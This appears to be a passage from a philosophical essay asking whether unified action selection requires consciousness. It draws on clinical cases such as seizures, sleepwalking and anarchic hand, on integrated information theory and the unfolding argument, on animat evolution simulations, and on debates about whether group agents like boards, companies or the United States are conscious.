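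During some seizures, people can still do more than routine tasks. In 1888 the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson published an account by a doctor he called Z, who felt a seizure coming on just as he was about to examine a patient. The next thing Z knew, he was at his desk talking to someone else. He found that he had examined the patient, diagnosed pneumonia at the base of the left lung and sent him to bed. Z examined the man again and reached the same diagnosis.

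Medical diagnosis is a skill, but it isn't a fixed routine, because the doctor has to respond to what he hears in this patient's chest. If Z felt nothing, this would be an impressive case of flexible action without consciousness. Z himself wasn't sure whether the first diagnosis was unconscious or only unremembered. His doubt was sensible, because seizures of this kind often involve parts of the temporal lobe that people need to form memories. He might have been fully conscious and not remembered it afterwards. Penfield's walker might also have been conscious and forgotten it. A child who stares blankly and doesn't answer during an absence seizure is more likely to be unconscious, but she also does much less.

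### Sleepwalking

Sleepwalkers can get out of bed, open doors and go downstairs. In 1987 a Canadian man, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home and killed his mother-in-law. A jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him. If the jury was right, a sleepwalker can coordinate a long series of actions and respond to the road while driving.

Sleepwalking usually begins when someone partly wakes from deep sleep. Michele Terzaghi and his colleagues (2009) recorded a related kind of confused awakening in a patient with epilepsy who already had electrodes in his brain. The areas that control movement showed activity like that of a waking brain, while parts of the frontal and parietal cortex still showed the slow waves of deep sleep. So the brain can apparently be awake enough to move but not to reason properly.

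Sleepwalkers may have experiences during their episodes. In 2024 Jacinthe Cataldi, Francesca Siclari and their colleagues recorded episodes of sleepwalking and similar disorders in the laboratory and questioned people immediately afterwards. People described an experience after 56% of the episodes. After another 25%, they said they had been experiencing something but couldn't recall what. They reported no experience after the remaining 19%.

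Many sleepwalkers are therefore probably acting on something like a dream. A man who leaps out of bed because he dreams that the ceiling is falling has picked an action that suits the dream but not his real surroundings, and his experience may well help to explain it. The 19% are more interesting to a sceptic about consciousness, and prompt questioning makes them better evidence than a failure to remember anything the next morning. But people could still forget an experience in the few seconds it takes to wake up. Researchers would also need to show that behaviour in these episodes was as flexible as in the others, since sitting up and looking around doesn't require much action-selection.

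### A hand with its own plans

In anarchic hand syndrome, one hand does purposeful things that the person doesn't intend. Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues described a woman whose left hand, to her dismay, picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. The condition often follows damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes or to the corpus callosum, and de Haan and colleagues note that it can appear temporarily after split-brain surgery.

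Yankulova and colleagues point out that such a hand can use tools skilfully but doesn't respond to the full context. It seems to perform a familiar action suggested by the object in front of it, whether or not the time is right. This is a sort of selection, but by part of the body rather than the whole person. The hand's failure to respond to the full context fits Morsella's theory that urges have to meet in consciousness to shape an action together.

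The woman saw and felt what her hand was doing, and was embarrassed by it, so her behaviour wasn't unconscious. But she had no sense of having intended it and couldn't easily stop it. Unless her damaged brain contained a second subject who wanted the fish bones, she had one stream of experience and two competing sources of action. Anarchic hand is therefore fairly good evidence that a unified consciousness doesn't guarantee unified action.

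### Experience without action

It is much easier to show that people can have experiences without acting than that they can act without experience, because people can report experiences they remember, while a missing memory has several possible explanations. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare, a drug that blocks signals from nerves to muscles. They kept him breathing artificially. Afterwards he said he had been awake throughout and accurately described what had happened.

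Anaesthetists also use paralysing drugs during surgery, and they can check for awareness by putting a tight cuff on one arm so the drug doesn't reach the hand. In a 2017 study led by Robert Sanders, 12 of 260 patients squeezed a researcher's hand on request after the anaesthetist had put in a breathing tube. Patients who respond this way usually remember nothing about it. This is another reason to be careful with Dr Z, since people can follow an instruction, and perhaps feel pain, without forming a memory they can report later.

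People can still choose actions while they are paralysed. Smith could decide to lift a finger even though the finger stayed still. Similarly, the brainstem blocks most movement during the sleep stage in which people have most of their vivid dreams, but a dreamer can still decide to run from a lion. Some people who realise they are dreaming can even make eye movements they agreed on with researchers beforehand. These cases are strong evidence that experience doesn't need bodily movement, but they aren't evidence that it can occur without action selection.

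Akinetic mutism comes closer to the animal Block imagined, which has lost rational control but still has experiences. People with this condition lie awake and may follow others with their eyes, but hardly speak or move. In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who had recovered from akinetic mutism caused by a stroke. She said she had been able to follow conversations but hadn't replied because she had nothing to say and her mind had felt empty. If her memory was accurate, she was conscious but had very little inclination to act. She still moved her eyes, though, so she had not completely lost the ability to select actions.

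### Could an animal be conscious without being in charge?

In 2024 the biologist Thurston Lacalli asked whether consciousness could have evolved before animals had agency. He defined agency strictly, as the ability to change a sequence of reflexes as it happens. He described three ways a conscious sensation might affect behaviour, only one of which gives the animal agency in this sense.

The simplest case is a reflex with a sensation built into it. Suppose two nerve pathways produce the same movement, and in one of them an electromagnetic field in the brain strengthens the signal. If animals that rely more on this pathway leave more offspring, it will gradually replace the other. If the field also produces a sensation, the animal has a conscious reflex. The sensation affects what the animal does, but natural selection made the change over many generations, and the animal can't use the sensation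 to do anything differently.

Lacalli's other conscious reflex changes during an animal's life. When a nestling thrashes about and bumps into something hard, the pain makes it stop moving for a while. The connections behind its clumsiest movements get less use, so its developing brain removes them. The nestling becomes better coordinated because of what it felt, without remembering the bumps or deciding to be more careful. In Lacalli's scheme, deliberate choice requires a memory of particular events, such as seeing a predator in a certain tree.

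Lacalli says it isn't clear that either kind of conscious reflex exists. The built-in kind also depends on the controversial idea that electromagnetic fields in the brain produce experience. Conscious reflexes are therefore only a possibility. We have much better evidence, from Smith and the woman with akinetic mutism, that experience can continue when action mostly stops.

His proposal also separates consciousness from deliberate control, but not necessarily from action selection. An animal made entirely of conscious reflexes could still have circuits that let one reflex suppress another. At the waterhole it might feel afraid and run, unable to do anything else.

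## Does consciousness depend on how the integration is wired?

Researchers who study split-brain patients and sleepwalkers have to infer experience from what people do and say. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, instead offers a test based on how a system's parts affect each other. It is the best-known attempt to identify consciousness with a kind of integration. If it is correct, integration of that kind is consciousness, as the third step of the argument requires. But the theory also implies that an agent could settle on single actions without this integration, and so without consciousness.

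### Measuring integration by cutting connections

Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, starts from properties he considers essential to every experience and infers what a physical system needs in order to have them. One of these properties is unity. Someone who watches a lion run sees its colour, shape and movement together. Tononi infers that a conscious system must also be a whole, so that dividing it would destroy some of the effects its parts have on each other.

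Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, explain how to calculate a system's integrated information, usually written Φ (the Greek letter phi):

1. Choose a set of connected units and note which are on and which are off.
2. Work out how much the present state of each unit, and of each combination of units, narrows down what the set could have been doing one step ago and what it could do next.
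3. Divide the set into two parts. Replace the signals that run from one part to the other with random noise, but leave the signals in the opposite direction alone.
4. Calculate how much this changes the results of step 2.
5. Repeat this for every possible division. Φ is the loss from the division that does the least damage.

A set scores above zero only if every part of it both affects the rest and responds to the rest. In a feed-forward network, signals travel from the inputs towards the outputs and never return. Such a network can always be divided into an earlier and a later part, with no connections running from the later part back to the earlier one. Cutting connections in that direction changes nothing, so the network scores zero whatever it does.

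Many overlapping groups of neurons in a brain would score above zero, but the theory counts only the highest-scoring group as conscious. Two small groups that inhibit each other would have a very faint experience by themselves in a dish, but no experience of their own inside an antelope if they belonged to a larger group with a higher score. A split-brain patient would have two streams of experience if each hemisphere scored higher than the two together.

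Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, because there are too many combinations of neurons. Researchers use rough substitutes, which are high when people are awake and low in dreamless sleep and coma. This is encouraging for the theory, although the 2025 trial didn't find the lasting synchrony that its supporters predicted. The theory also has strange consequences. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have an arbitrarily high Φ, even if it did nothing useful. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. If he is right, a thing can be conscious without selecting any actions.

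### Two robots that behave alike

A hypothetical robot antelope can either drink or keep watch. It starts by drinking and switches activity whenever a buzzer sounds. Its controller has two units, A and B, which both start off. At each step, A is on if either the buzzer is sounding or B was on at the previous step, but not both. B follows the same rule, with A's previous state in place of B's. The robot keeps watch when A is on and drinks when A is off.

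Suppose the buzzer is silent and A is on. B will then be on at the next step. If an engineer replaced the signal from A to B with coin tosses, B would be equally likely to be on or off. Cutting the connection from B to A in the same way would make A just as unpredictable. The only way to divide the pair is to separate A from B, and a cut in either direction loses information about the next step, so the pair scores above zero.

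The engineer now builds a second controller. One unit stores the latest signal from the buzzer and passes it at the next step to another unit, which stores it for one more step. An output unit is on if the current signal and the two stored ones include an odd number of buzzes. Signals flow only from the buzzer towards the output, so this controller scores zero.

There are eight possible patterns of sound and silence over three steps, and the two robots respond identically to all of them:

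| Buzzer at steps 1, 2 and 3 | What both robots do |
|---|---|
| silent, silent, silent | drink, drink, drink |
| silent, silent, sound | drink, drink, watch |
| silent, sound, silent | drink, watch, watch |
| silent, sound, sound | drink, watch, drink |
| sound, silent, silent | watch, watch, watch |
| sound, silent, sound | watch, watch, drink |
| sound, sound, silent | watch, drink, drink |
| sound, sound, sound | watch, drink, watch |

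The two robots perform the same function with different causal organisation. Each does one thing at a time and keeps doing it until it gets a signal to change. According to integrated information theory, the robot with feedback has a tiny amount of experience and the one without has none.

### What happens at the fourth step?

If the buzzer sounds only once, at the start, the robot with feedback keeps watch for as long as it runs. The copy keeps watch for three steps and then goes back to drinking, because the buzz has dropped out of its memory. Each storage unit the engineer added would postpone this mistake by only one step. If the controllers updated ten times a second for ten years, the copy would need more than three billion storage units to keep watch throughout.

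This limitation matters for an agent that persists. The woman who planned to sell her house before her operation had to remember the plan for a week. A long enough chain of units could hold it for that long, but no chain of fixed length could hold it indefinitely. If an agent's actions can depend on something that happened arbitrarily long ago, a finite feed-forward copy of the agent will eventually take a wrong action.

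But real animals die, and for any maximum lifespan, some copy is long enough to cover it. An agent that responds only to recent events is even easier to copy, because the copy doesn't need more memory the longer the agent lives.

A much simpler version of the second robot could use a single unit that responds to the buzzer and to its own previous state. It could switch correctly between drinking and watching forever. The unit has feedback only to itself, and it still scores zero on the 2014 version of the measure because a single unit has no parts to separate. So an agent that persists indefinitely needs some way to retain information about the past, but this example doesn't need the kind of feedback between parts that the theory identifies with consciousness.

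Engineers can't always replace a complicated network with units that respond only to themselves and to earlier units. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) mentions a more general method, Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, which rebuilds a machine as a series of simpler machines, each influencing only the later ones. The simpler machines may need their own memory, so the score of the whole depends partly on how an engineer builds each one.

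### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use feed-forward copies to attack every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. Their targets include recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed. On his theory, people consciously see something when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. "Unfolding" a network means replacing its feedback with a longer one-way network. The argument has four premises:

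1. Scientists study consciousness with physical measurements that ultimately depend on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it looks inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which kind does.

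Doerig and colleagues conclude that integrated information theory is either false or outside science. Suppose a feed-forward copy of a person's brain says it enjoys music and complains that its back hurts, exactly as the person would. If defenders of the theory accept that the copy is conscious, they have to give up the theory, because the copy has zero integrated information. If they deny it, no experiment can support them, and their only reason for denying it is the theory.

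An engineer could also give a feed-forward network any score without changing its behavior, by inserting a high-scoring device and adding units that cancel the device's effect on the output. Doerig and colleagues describe a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it is smelling ham.

To answer the objection that a feed-forward human brain would be far too big to build, Doerig and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an implant replaces only the part of a patient's brain that processes sound. The implant sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the original did, so the patient still says that the rain sounds like music to her. The theory's defenders would have to say that her experience of sound had changed or disappeared, although she sincerely insists that it hasn't.

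They also point out that programs with and without feedback have both played Atari video games better than people. This is weaker support, because two programs can get similar scores without making the same moves.

### Can defenders of the theory look inside?

A defender who keeps behaviour as the evidence could reply, for example, that a feed-forward copy isn't identical because it will eventually run out of memory. But every experiment ends, and an engineer could make the copy long enough to outlast it. The reply also fails for the robot with a single self-connected unit, which never runs out of memory.

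The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues gave a more radical reply. According to *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about their paper, they think that a theory of consciousness should start from experience, and that Doerig's group assumed a behaviourist or functionalist view without defending it. They also think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being when comparing one with an unfamiliar machine. On this view, behaviour is no longer the decisive evidence, so a machine could pass every test of conversation and still have no experience.

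Giving this up isn't unreasonable. Few people who knew how Block's look-up machine worked inside would think it was conscious just because it conversed as well as Aunt Bubbles. As Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note, systems of very different internal complexity can behave similarly. But human brains have a great deal in common besides feedback. They are made of living cells, have similar chemistry, and control bodies. We can't tell from our own case which of these shared features matters.

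Someone could instead reject the premise about brain activity. Researchers might find out which activity accompanies reports in healthy adults and then use it to assess people who can't report anything. Behaviour would no longer be the only evidence, but reports would still be needed to calibrate the measure. This approach is sensible in medicine, where patients' brains resemble those of the people used for calibration. It doesn't help much with a feed-forward copy. In healthy adults, the feedback and the functions it performs always occur together, so measuring their brains can't show which of the two is responsible for experience.

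The unfolding argument may also apply to global workspace theory, which Doerig and colleagues exempt. They do so on the grounds that broadcasting is a function, and a feed-forward network can perform it by copying the workspace's contents from each layer to the next. But an enormous look-up table could give the same answers without broadcasting anything. Workspace theorists would then face the same choice between admitting that the table is conscious and denying it without any possible evidence from behaviour.

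Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, ask more generally how anyone could falsify such a theory. They say researchers have to find a mismatch between the experience the theory predicts and the experience the person reports. If engineers can change the inside of a system without changing its reports, they can produce mismatches for many theories, not just those about feedback. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies in defence of functionalist theories. These theories seem safest when they define consciousness purely by inputs and outputs, but then they have to count the look-up table as conscious. Anyone who thinks inner organisation matters will need evidence besides reports.

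Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer those who want to start from experience. They argue that the theory makes consciousness causally useless, because a person would say the same things whatever she experienced. If so, we have no reason to trust reports of experience, including those Tononi relied on to decide which properties of experience are essential.

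The charge that consciousness would be useless seems too strong. Block's hydraulic computer uses water to compute, even though an electrical computer needs no water. Similarly, the feedback in someone's brain helps to produce her reports, even though a different structure could have produced the same ones. The point about trust is harder to answer. If a feed-forward copy would describe its experiences just as confidently without having any, we can't learn from confident descriptions that experience has a certain structure.

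Both sides accept that a feed-forward system could do what a system with feedback does. If integrated information theory is true, not even the laws of nature make consciousness necessary for unified action-selection. If Doerig and colleagues are right, the feed-forward system might be conscious, but only because of what it does. Either way, integrated information can't make both the second and third steps of the three-step argument true.

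### Evolving creatures with and without integration

Even if feedback isn't necessary, it might be the best design. Albantakis and colleagues tested this by simulating the evolution of creatures they call animats, which play a game like Tetris. An animat is three squares wide, with a sensor at each end and a gap between them. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat has to catch some sizes and avoid others. At each step it can move left, move right or stay still.

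The animat's brain had two sensors, two motors and up to four other units, none of them connected at first. A program tested each animat on 128 blocks, then made a new generation by copying the more successful ones more often, with random mutations. Each of four tasks had 50 separate runs of 60,000 generations.

The tasks differed mainly in how much memory they needed. In the first, only blocks to avoid could cover both sensors at once, so the animat could sometimes tell immediately whether to catch or avoid a block. It still needed some memory to tell which way the block was drifting. In the fourth, it had to combine information from at least three earlier steps.

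| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Best score with integration | Best score without integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 100% (briefly, in one run) | 96.1% |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 97.7% | 89.8% |

Thirteen runs of the first task ended with animats that never made a mistake, and seven of these animats had no integration. In the second task, six of the 22 perfect animats had none. No run of the fourth task was perfect, but all eight that ended above 90% produced integrated brains. Animats also evolved more integration in the first task when one sensor was disabled, which made them rely more on memory.

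The seven unintegrated animats that mastered the first task all had the same wiring. In each one, two units responded to their own previous states, like the single unit that could control the robot antelope. The animats had memory, but their parts didn't form a whole in the theory's sense.

Integration helped in the harder tasks because the animats' brains were so small. Units that affect each other can do things together that none of them can do alone. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, say that integrated animats did better because they could fit more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. Albantakis and colleagues write that an animat with enough units and time could do any task without integration. They couldn't rule out that four unintegrated units would be enough for the hardest task.

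Integrated solutions may also have been easier for evolution to find. Among all the animats that mastered the first task at any point, those with integrated brains showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, and those without showed only 44. If there are more ways to succeed with integration, random mutations are more likely to produce one of them. The number of successful animats with integrated brains therefore depends partly on how evolution searches.

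These experiments are good evidence that integration is an efficient design for an agent with few parts and a lot to remember. Doerig and colleagues make a similar point about real brains, which they think have feedback because they have to fit inside a skull. This supports the weaker claim that evolution favoured integration. It supports the claim that evolution favoured consciousness only if integrated information theory is true, because nothing in the game depended on whether an animat felt anything.

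The game is also a very limited test of conflict. If both of an animat's motors switch on, it stays where it is, so contradictory commands harm it much less than they would an antelope.

### Does integration measure agency?

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compares two animats that perform the first task perfectly, only one of which has an integrated brain. She argues that only the integrated one contains a separate entity, because some of its units constrain each other and so create a boundary between themselves and everything else. The other brain is just a series of switches, and any boundary around them would be the observer's choice. Albantakis concludes that we can't tell from watching a creature chase blocks whether it has goals of its own.

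She is right that behaviour can mislead us about what is inside. But both animats are agents if an agent is something that settles on actions and carries them out with one body. Her boundary matters for the separate question of whether there is anything that benefits from success.

Desmond and Huneman (2022) suggest separating the measure from consciousness altogether. In *The integrated information theory of agency*, one of the responses to a critique of integrated information theory by Merker and colleagues, they say they think measures of integration are easier to interpret as measures of agency than of consciousness. They call agency and consciousness "duals" in many respects, but not all, meaning roughly that features of one correspond to features of the other.

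An important advantage of this proposal is that nobody would have to explain why integration feels like anything, and researchers could look inside a system to see whether it was an agent without relying on its reports. But the examples that count against Φ as a measure of consciousness also count against it as a measure of agency. Aaronson's grid would score very high without doing anything, and seven animats scored zero while playing perfectly. Φ could still measure how tightly a system's parts are bound together, which is one of Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria for agency, but it doesn't measure how well the system selects its actions.

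Another response to Merker's critique tries to explain why consciousness is unified. Integrated information theory derives this unity from its rule that only the highest-scoring of several overlapping groups counts as conscious, which critics regard as a stipulation. The alternative explains it through learning. When an antelope hears a rustle, some circuits in its brain might treat it as a predator and others as a pile of leaves, but only one interpretation ends up guiding its body. If the antelope runs and escapes, the circuits responsible should become stronger, but each circuit has access only to its own calculation. All of them therefore need a signal about which option the animal took and how it turned out. On this hypothesis, consciousness evolved to provide that signal, and it presents one thing at a time because the animal took only one action at a time.

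This reverses the usual explanation, because consciousness comes after the competition and records the result. It therefore can't have settled the competition, though it may help the antelope choose better next time. The hypothesis gives consciousness a clear function, but it is doubtful that this function requires experience, since computer programs can learn by sending a signal about success or failure to all their parts. Under the proposal, a system can represent and choose among alternatives without being conscious, and experience also depends on particular features of living cells. If so, the need to assign credit explains at most why experience is unified in creatures that already have it.

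Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a condition of agency that doesn't mention experience. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system responds to its present input and keeps no memory. A Class II system has a memory, but the rule by which it responds is fixed. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done. If *T* is the rule that turns an input into a response, and *G* is the way the rule changes, then:

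- response now = *T* now, applied to the input now, plus random error
- *T* at the next step = *G* applied to *T* now and the response now

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, whatever they are made of. They say this condition is necessary but not sufficient. Their example of a Class III system is a simulated electrical component that gradually adjusts its sensitivity, which few people would call an agent.

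By this test, the robot antelope isn't an agent, because it always responds to the buzzer by the same rule. The animats, integrated or not, aren't agents either, because their wiring changes only between generations. An ordinary antelope passes, since it can learn to avoid a waterhole where it once met a lion. So this condition and Φ pick out different systems. An integrated animat has positive Φ but can't change its rules, while a single adjustable component can change its rules but has no parts to integrate.

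It can be hard to distinguish a memory from a changing rule. *T* changes but *G* stays the same, so someone could describe *T* as part of the system's memory and *G* as its fixed rule. The Class III system would then belong to Class II. Kagan and colleagues could answer that a good description should separate what a system stores from how it responds, but the best description may depend on what the observer wants to explain.

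They also warn that behaviour alone can't establish agency, because a system without the right mechanisms might imitate one that has them. Yet they detect adaptation in their simulated component partly by tracking how the relation between its input and output drifts over time. A large enough feed-forward network could reproduce that drift for as long as the test lasted. Researchers would have to examine the internal wiring of both systems to tell them apart, and then decide which differences matter for agency.

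## Can a group act as one agent without being conscious?

Philosophers use the term "group agent" for an organised group that forms and pursues aims as one agent. Courts and companies are possible examples. They decide what to do through meetings, votes, minutes and instructions, so someone who attended the meetings and read the minutes could follow most of the process. If a court is one agent, and it feels nothing beyond what its judges feel, then an agent can select its actions in a unified way without being conscious.

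### What makes a group an agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea of group agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011) by defining agents in general and then asking whether any groups fit the definition. List's *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015) explains that an agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires about how they should be, and the ability to act on those desires in line with those beliefs. Any state that plays the right role counts as a belief or desire. Dogs and some robots qualify as agents. A thermostat might barely qualify, but we gain little by calling it an agent because a mechanical explanation is simpler.

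The people who happen to be in a supermarket at noon aren't a group agent, because nothing organises them. Two friends carrying a sofa aren't one either. Each intends to get the sofa downstairs and adjusts to the other, and their separate intentions explain everything they do. List calls this joint agency.

A company is different, because economists can often predict what it will do by treating the company itself as pursuing profit. List argues that we should believe, at least provisionally, in the things our best theories refer to, and some of the best social science theories refer to groups with beliefs and aims. A sceptic could answer that a group agent, like a decision on James's view, is only a useful way of talking. A stronger argument for group agents starts from what happens when people vote.

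### A board that contradicts itself

Suppose three people run the reserve where the antelope lives. They agree to dig a well if and only if the waterhole is going to dry up (*p*) and a well would reach water (*q*).

| | *p*: the waterhole will dry up | *q*: a well would reach water | *p* and *q*: dig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

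Each member's views are consistent, but the board accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). It generalises a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts, where one majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant isn't liable.

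The contradiction matters because the board has to act on its votes. In March it votes that the waterhole will dry up, and sells the pump that draws from it. In April it votes that a well would reach water, and pays a driller a deposit. In May it votes that the two claims are not both true, and cancels the well. It has now spent money on a well it won't dig and sold the pump it needs if there is no well. Pettit argues that any group that avows purposes will face this problem and has to solve it by being rational as a group. Asking the members to think more carefully won't help, because none of them has made a logical mistake.

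The board could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. It would then dig, although two of the three members are against it. If it instead voted only on whether to dig, it would not dig, but it would have no official view about the waterhole when someone offered to buy the pump.

A third method is to treat earlier votes as binding, but then the result depends on the order of the questions, and every order overrules the majority on one of them. If the board votes on *p* and then *q*, it has to dig. If it votes on *p* and then on "*p* and *q*", it has to reject *q*, which most members believe. If it votes on *q* and then on "*p* and *q*", it has to reject *p*, which most members believe.

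In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this difficulty affects every voting rule that counts all members equally and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question. No such rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these, even when each member's views are consistent. To be consistent, a group therefore has to let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others.

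This is a kind of system-level integration, produced by a procedure instead of nerves. It can also give the group a view that no member holds. Suppose the board adds a third condition, that the reserve can afford a well, and each member rejects a different condition. Each condition passes two to one, so a board that votes on the conditions will dig a well that Ana, Ben and Cleo all oppose.

The dilemma is good evidence for the second step of the three-step argument, that settling on single actions takes integration. A group needs integration even more than an antelope does, because it has many bodies and no final common path where conflicting orders must meet. But the integration it needs is simple enough for a clerk to supply by keeping the minutes and applying the logic of "and".

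### List's argument that groups feel almost nothing

List thinks that group agents have little or no experience of their own. His argument runs like this:

1. Some groups are agents because of the way they function.
2. The way a system functions doesn't tell us whether it has experiences unless we also know which functional properties go with experience.
3. According to the most promising proposal, a high level of experience requires a high level of integrated information (Φ).
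4. Group agents have low Φ.
5. Group agents therefore have very little experience, if any.

The first two premises don't use integrated information theory. List supports the second by distinguishing awareness from experience, much as Block distinguishes access from phenomenal consciousness. In List's view, the FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence if it has the evidence on file and acts on it. He also thinks a university can literally be asleep, with its offices shut and its email servers sending automatic replies, until a scandal wakes it up. But he sees no contradiction in an agent that has all the awareness of a person and no experience.

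The third premise takes its central claim from integrated information theory, and List reaches that claim mostly by eliminating alternatives. If all agents had experience, simple robots would have it. If experience required thoughts about one's own thoughts, most animals probably wouldn't have it. If it required a mammal's brain, we would still want to know what is special about such brains. Synchronised firing doesn't explain it, because neurons also fire in synchrony during seizures in which people lose consciousness. A global workspace explains awareness, which a group could have, but List doubts it explains experience.

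Eliminating rival theories doesn't solve the remaining theory's own problems, including the unfolding argument. List therefore calls his conclusion conditional. His condition is weaker than it could be, because he needs high Φ only to be necessary for rich experience, not sufficient. Aaronson's useless grid, which has high Φ and apparently no mind, is therefore not a counterexample.

List gives three reasons for the fourth premise, which relies on the theory's measure, Φ. First, the departments of a large organisation depend much more on their own staff than on each other. Second, the central body that steers an organisation would keep working fairly well if some of its members acted at random. On a board of nine that decides by majority, for example, a member who tossed a coin would change the result only when the other eight were evenly split. Third, most of the information processing in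 a group happens inside its members' heads. He concludes that a typical group agent's Φ would be far lower than that of a rat or a mouse. This is an informed guess, since nobody can calculate Φ for a rat or a company.

List adds a separate argument from integrated information theory's exclusion postulate, which says that only the highest-scoring of several overlapping systems is conscious. If each employee's brain scores higher than the company, the company has no experience, however well integrated it is. The argument depends entirely on the theory, and few people who reject the theory would accept the postulate.

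### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2014) defends almost the opposite conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialists think people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious too, and that intelligent aliens with very different bodies could be.

Schwitzgebel describes two imaginary species. Supersquids have brains spread through a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. They can detach their tentacles and send them across the sea without interrupting their thoughts. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads love Shakespeare, although none of the insects understands him. If we would count these creatures as conscious because of how they behave, then a conscious being can have physically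 separate parts, and those parts can be animals.

The United States then seems a reasonable candidate. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with around 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion in total. The United States has about 300 million people, each with around 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye. Schwitzgebel counts one eye per person and supposes that 1 in 300 of these cells is responding to something another person has done, which also gives 100 trillion connections. The country also uses its information to pursue goals and keep track of itself. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its people, and its diplomats announce its positions. Schwitzgebel thinks it responds to threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal does.

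The comparison of quantities is weak because it treats what a million people see at the same football match as a vast number of separate links, although they all receive nearly the same signal. Schwitzgebel grants that quantity isn't enough, since an enormous download wouldn't be conscious. His more important argument is that materialists explain consciousness by goals, self-monitoring and flexible responses, and the United States has all of these.

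Materialists who deny that the United States is conscious can look for something it lacks that consciousness requires. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness in humans requires very fast, synchronised communication. Schwitzgebel replies that this requirement would exclude aliens who behaved just as we do but thought slowly. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that the country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. For the same reason, we might deny experience to a mammoth steered by two tiny people chatting in its hump. But conscious animals may also get many of their abilities from their parts. A rabbit's visual system, for example, may detect a snake largely by itself and then pass on the result.

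François Kammerer, like Putnam and Tononi before him, defended a restriction on when conscious beings can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel objects that Tononi's exclusion postulate could have absurd results. If a single extra postal ballot made a huge election integrate more information than a voter's brain, every voter could lose consciousness without noticing.

Kammerer proposed a more sophisticated principle to avoid problems like this. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the new principle may not exclude real groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and that it seems designed to get the desired answer. The last complaint is the most serious, because a materialist who adds a condition just to exclude the United States hasn't discovered anything about consciousness. But we usually test a theory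 against cases we feel sure about, and many people feel surer that the United States has no experiences than they do about the antheads.

Schwitzgebel isn't certain of his conclusion. He says he may have given reasons to believe that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists, or given reasons to distrust grand theories of the mind.

### Tennis partners and platoons

Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021), thinks List rejected group consciousness too quickly, even if integrated information theory is correct. He answers List's three reasons for low Φ with examples of more tightly connected groups:

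- A company's public relations staff may not care what the personnel department is doing, but players in a football team depend on each other for every pass.
- A board may survive a member who votes at random, but a tennis player whose doubles partner moved at random would have to play quite differently.
- Long-term couples often rely on each other to remember things, and people in a brainstorming session produce ideas by combining each other's suggestions. In these cases, much of the important processing happens between people.

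These examples show that groups differ greatly, and that List's reasons fit large organisations best. They don't show that any group has high Φ. Kramer counts only information relevant to the group's task, such as a platoon's knowledge of where the enemy is, whereas Φ doesn't depend on what a system's states are about. The two brains in a doubles pair are full of internal connections, but the players influence each other only through what they see, hear and do.

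His best examples may also be the wrong sort of group. A doubles pair, like the friends with the sofa, seems to act jointly without forming a further agent. Courts and companies are much clearer cases of group agents, and they tend to be more loosely connected. So the groups that most need their own beliefs and aims may have the least of the integration the theory requires.

Kramer rejects the exclusion postulate because he thinks a group can have a perspective that none of its members has. A group might know the most common age among its members even if each member knows only her own. But a spreadsheet can contain the same fact, so this is at most evidence of awareness. He also has to explain how several people's experiences could combine into one. If one person sees only red and another sees only blue, it isn't clear what the pair would see. He suggests the group's experience would include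 whatever its task required. A platoon might hear a shot that only some of its soldiers heard, and a company might be conscious only during working hours.

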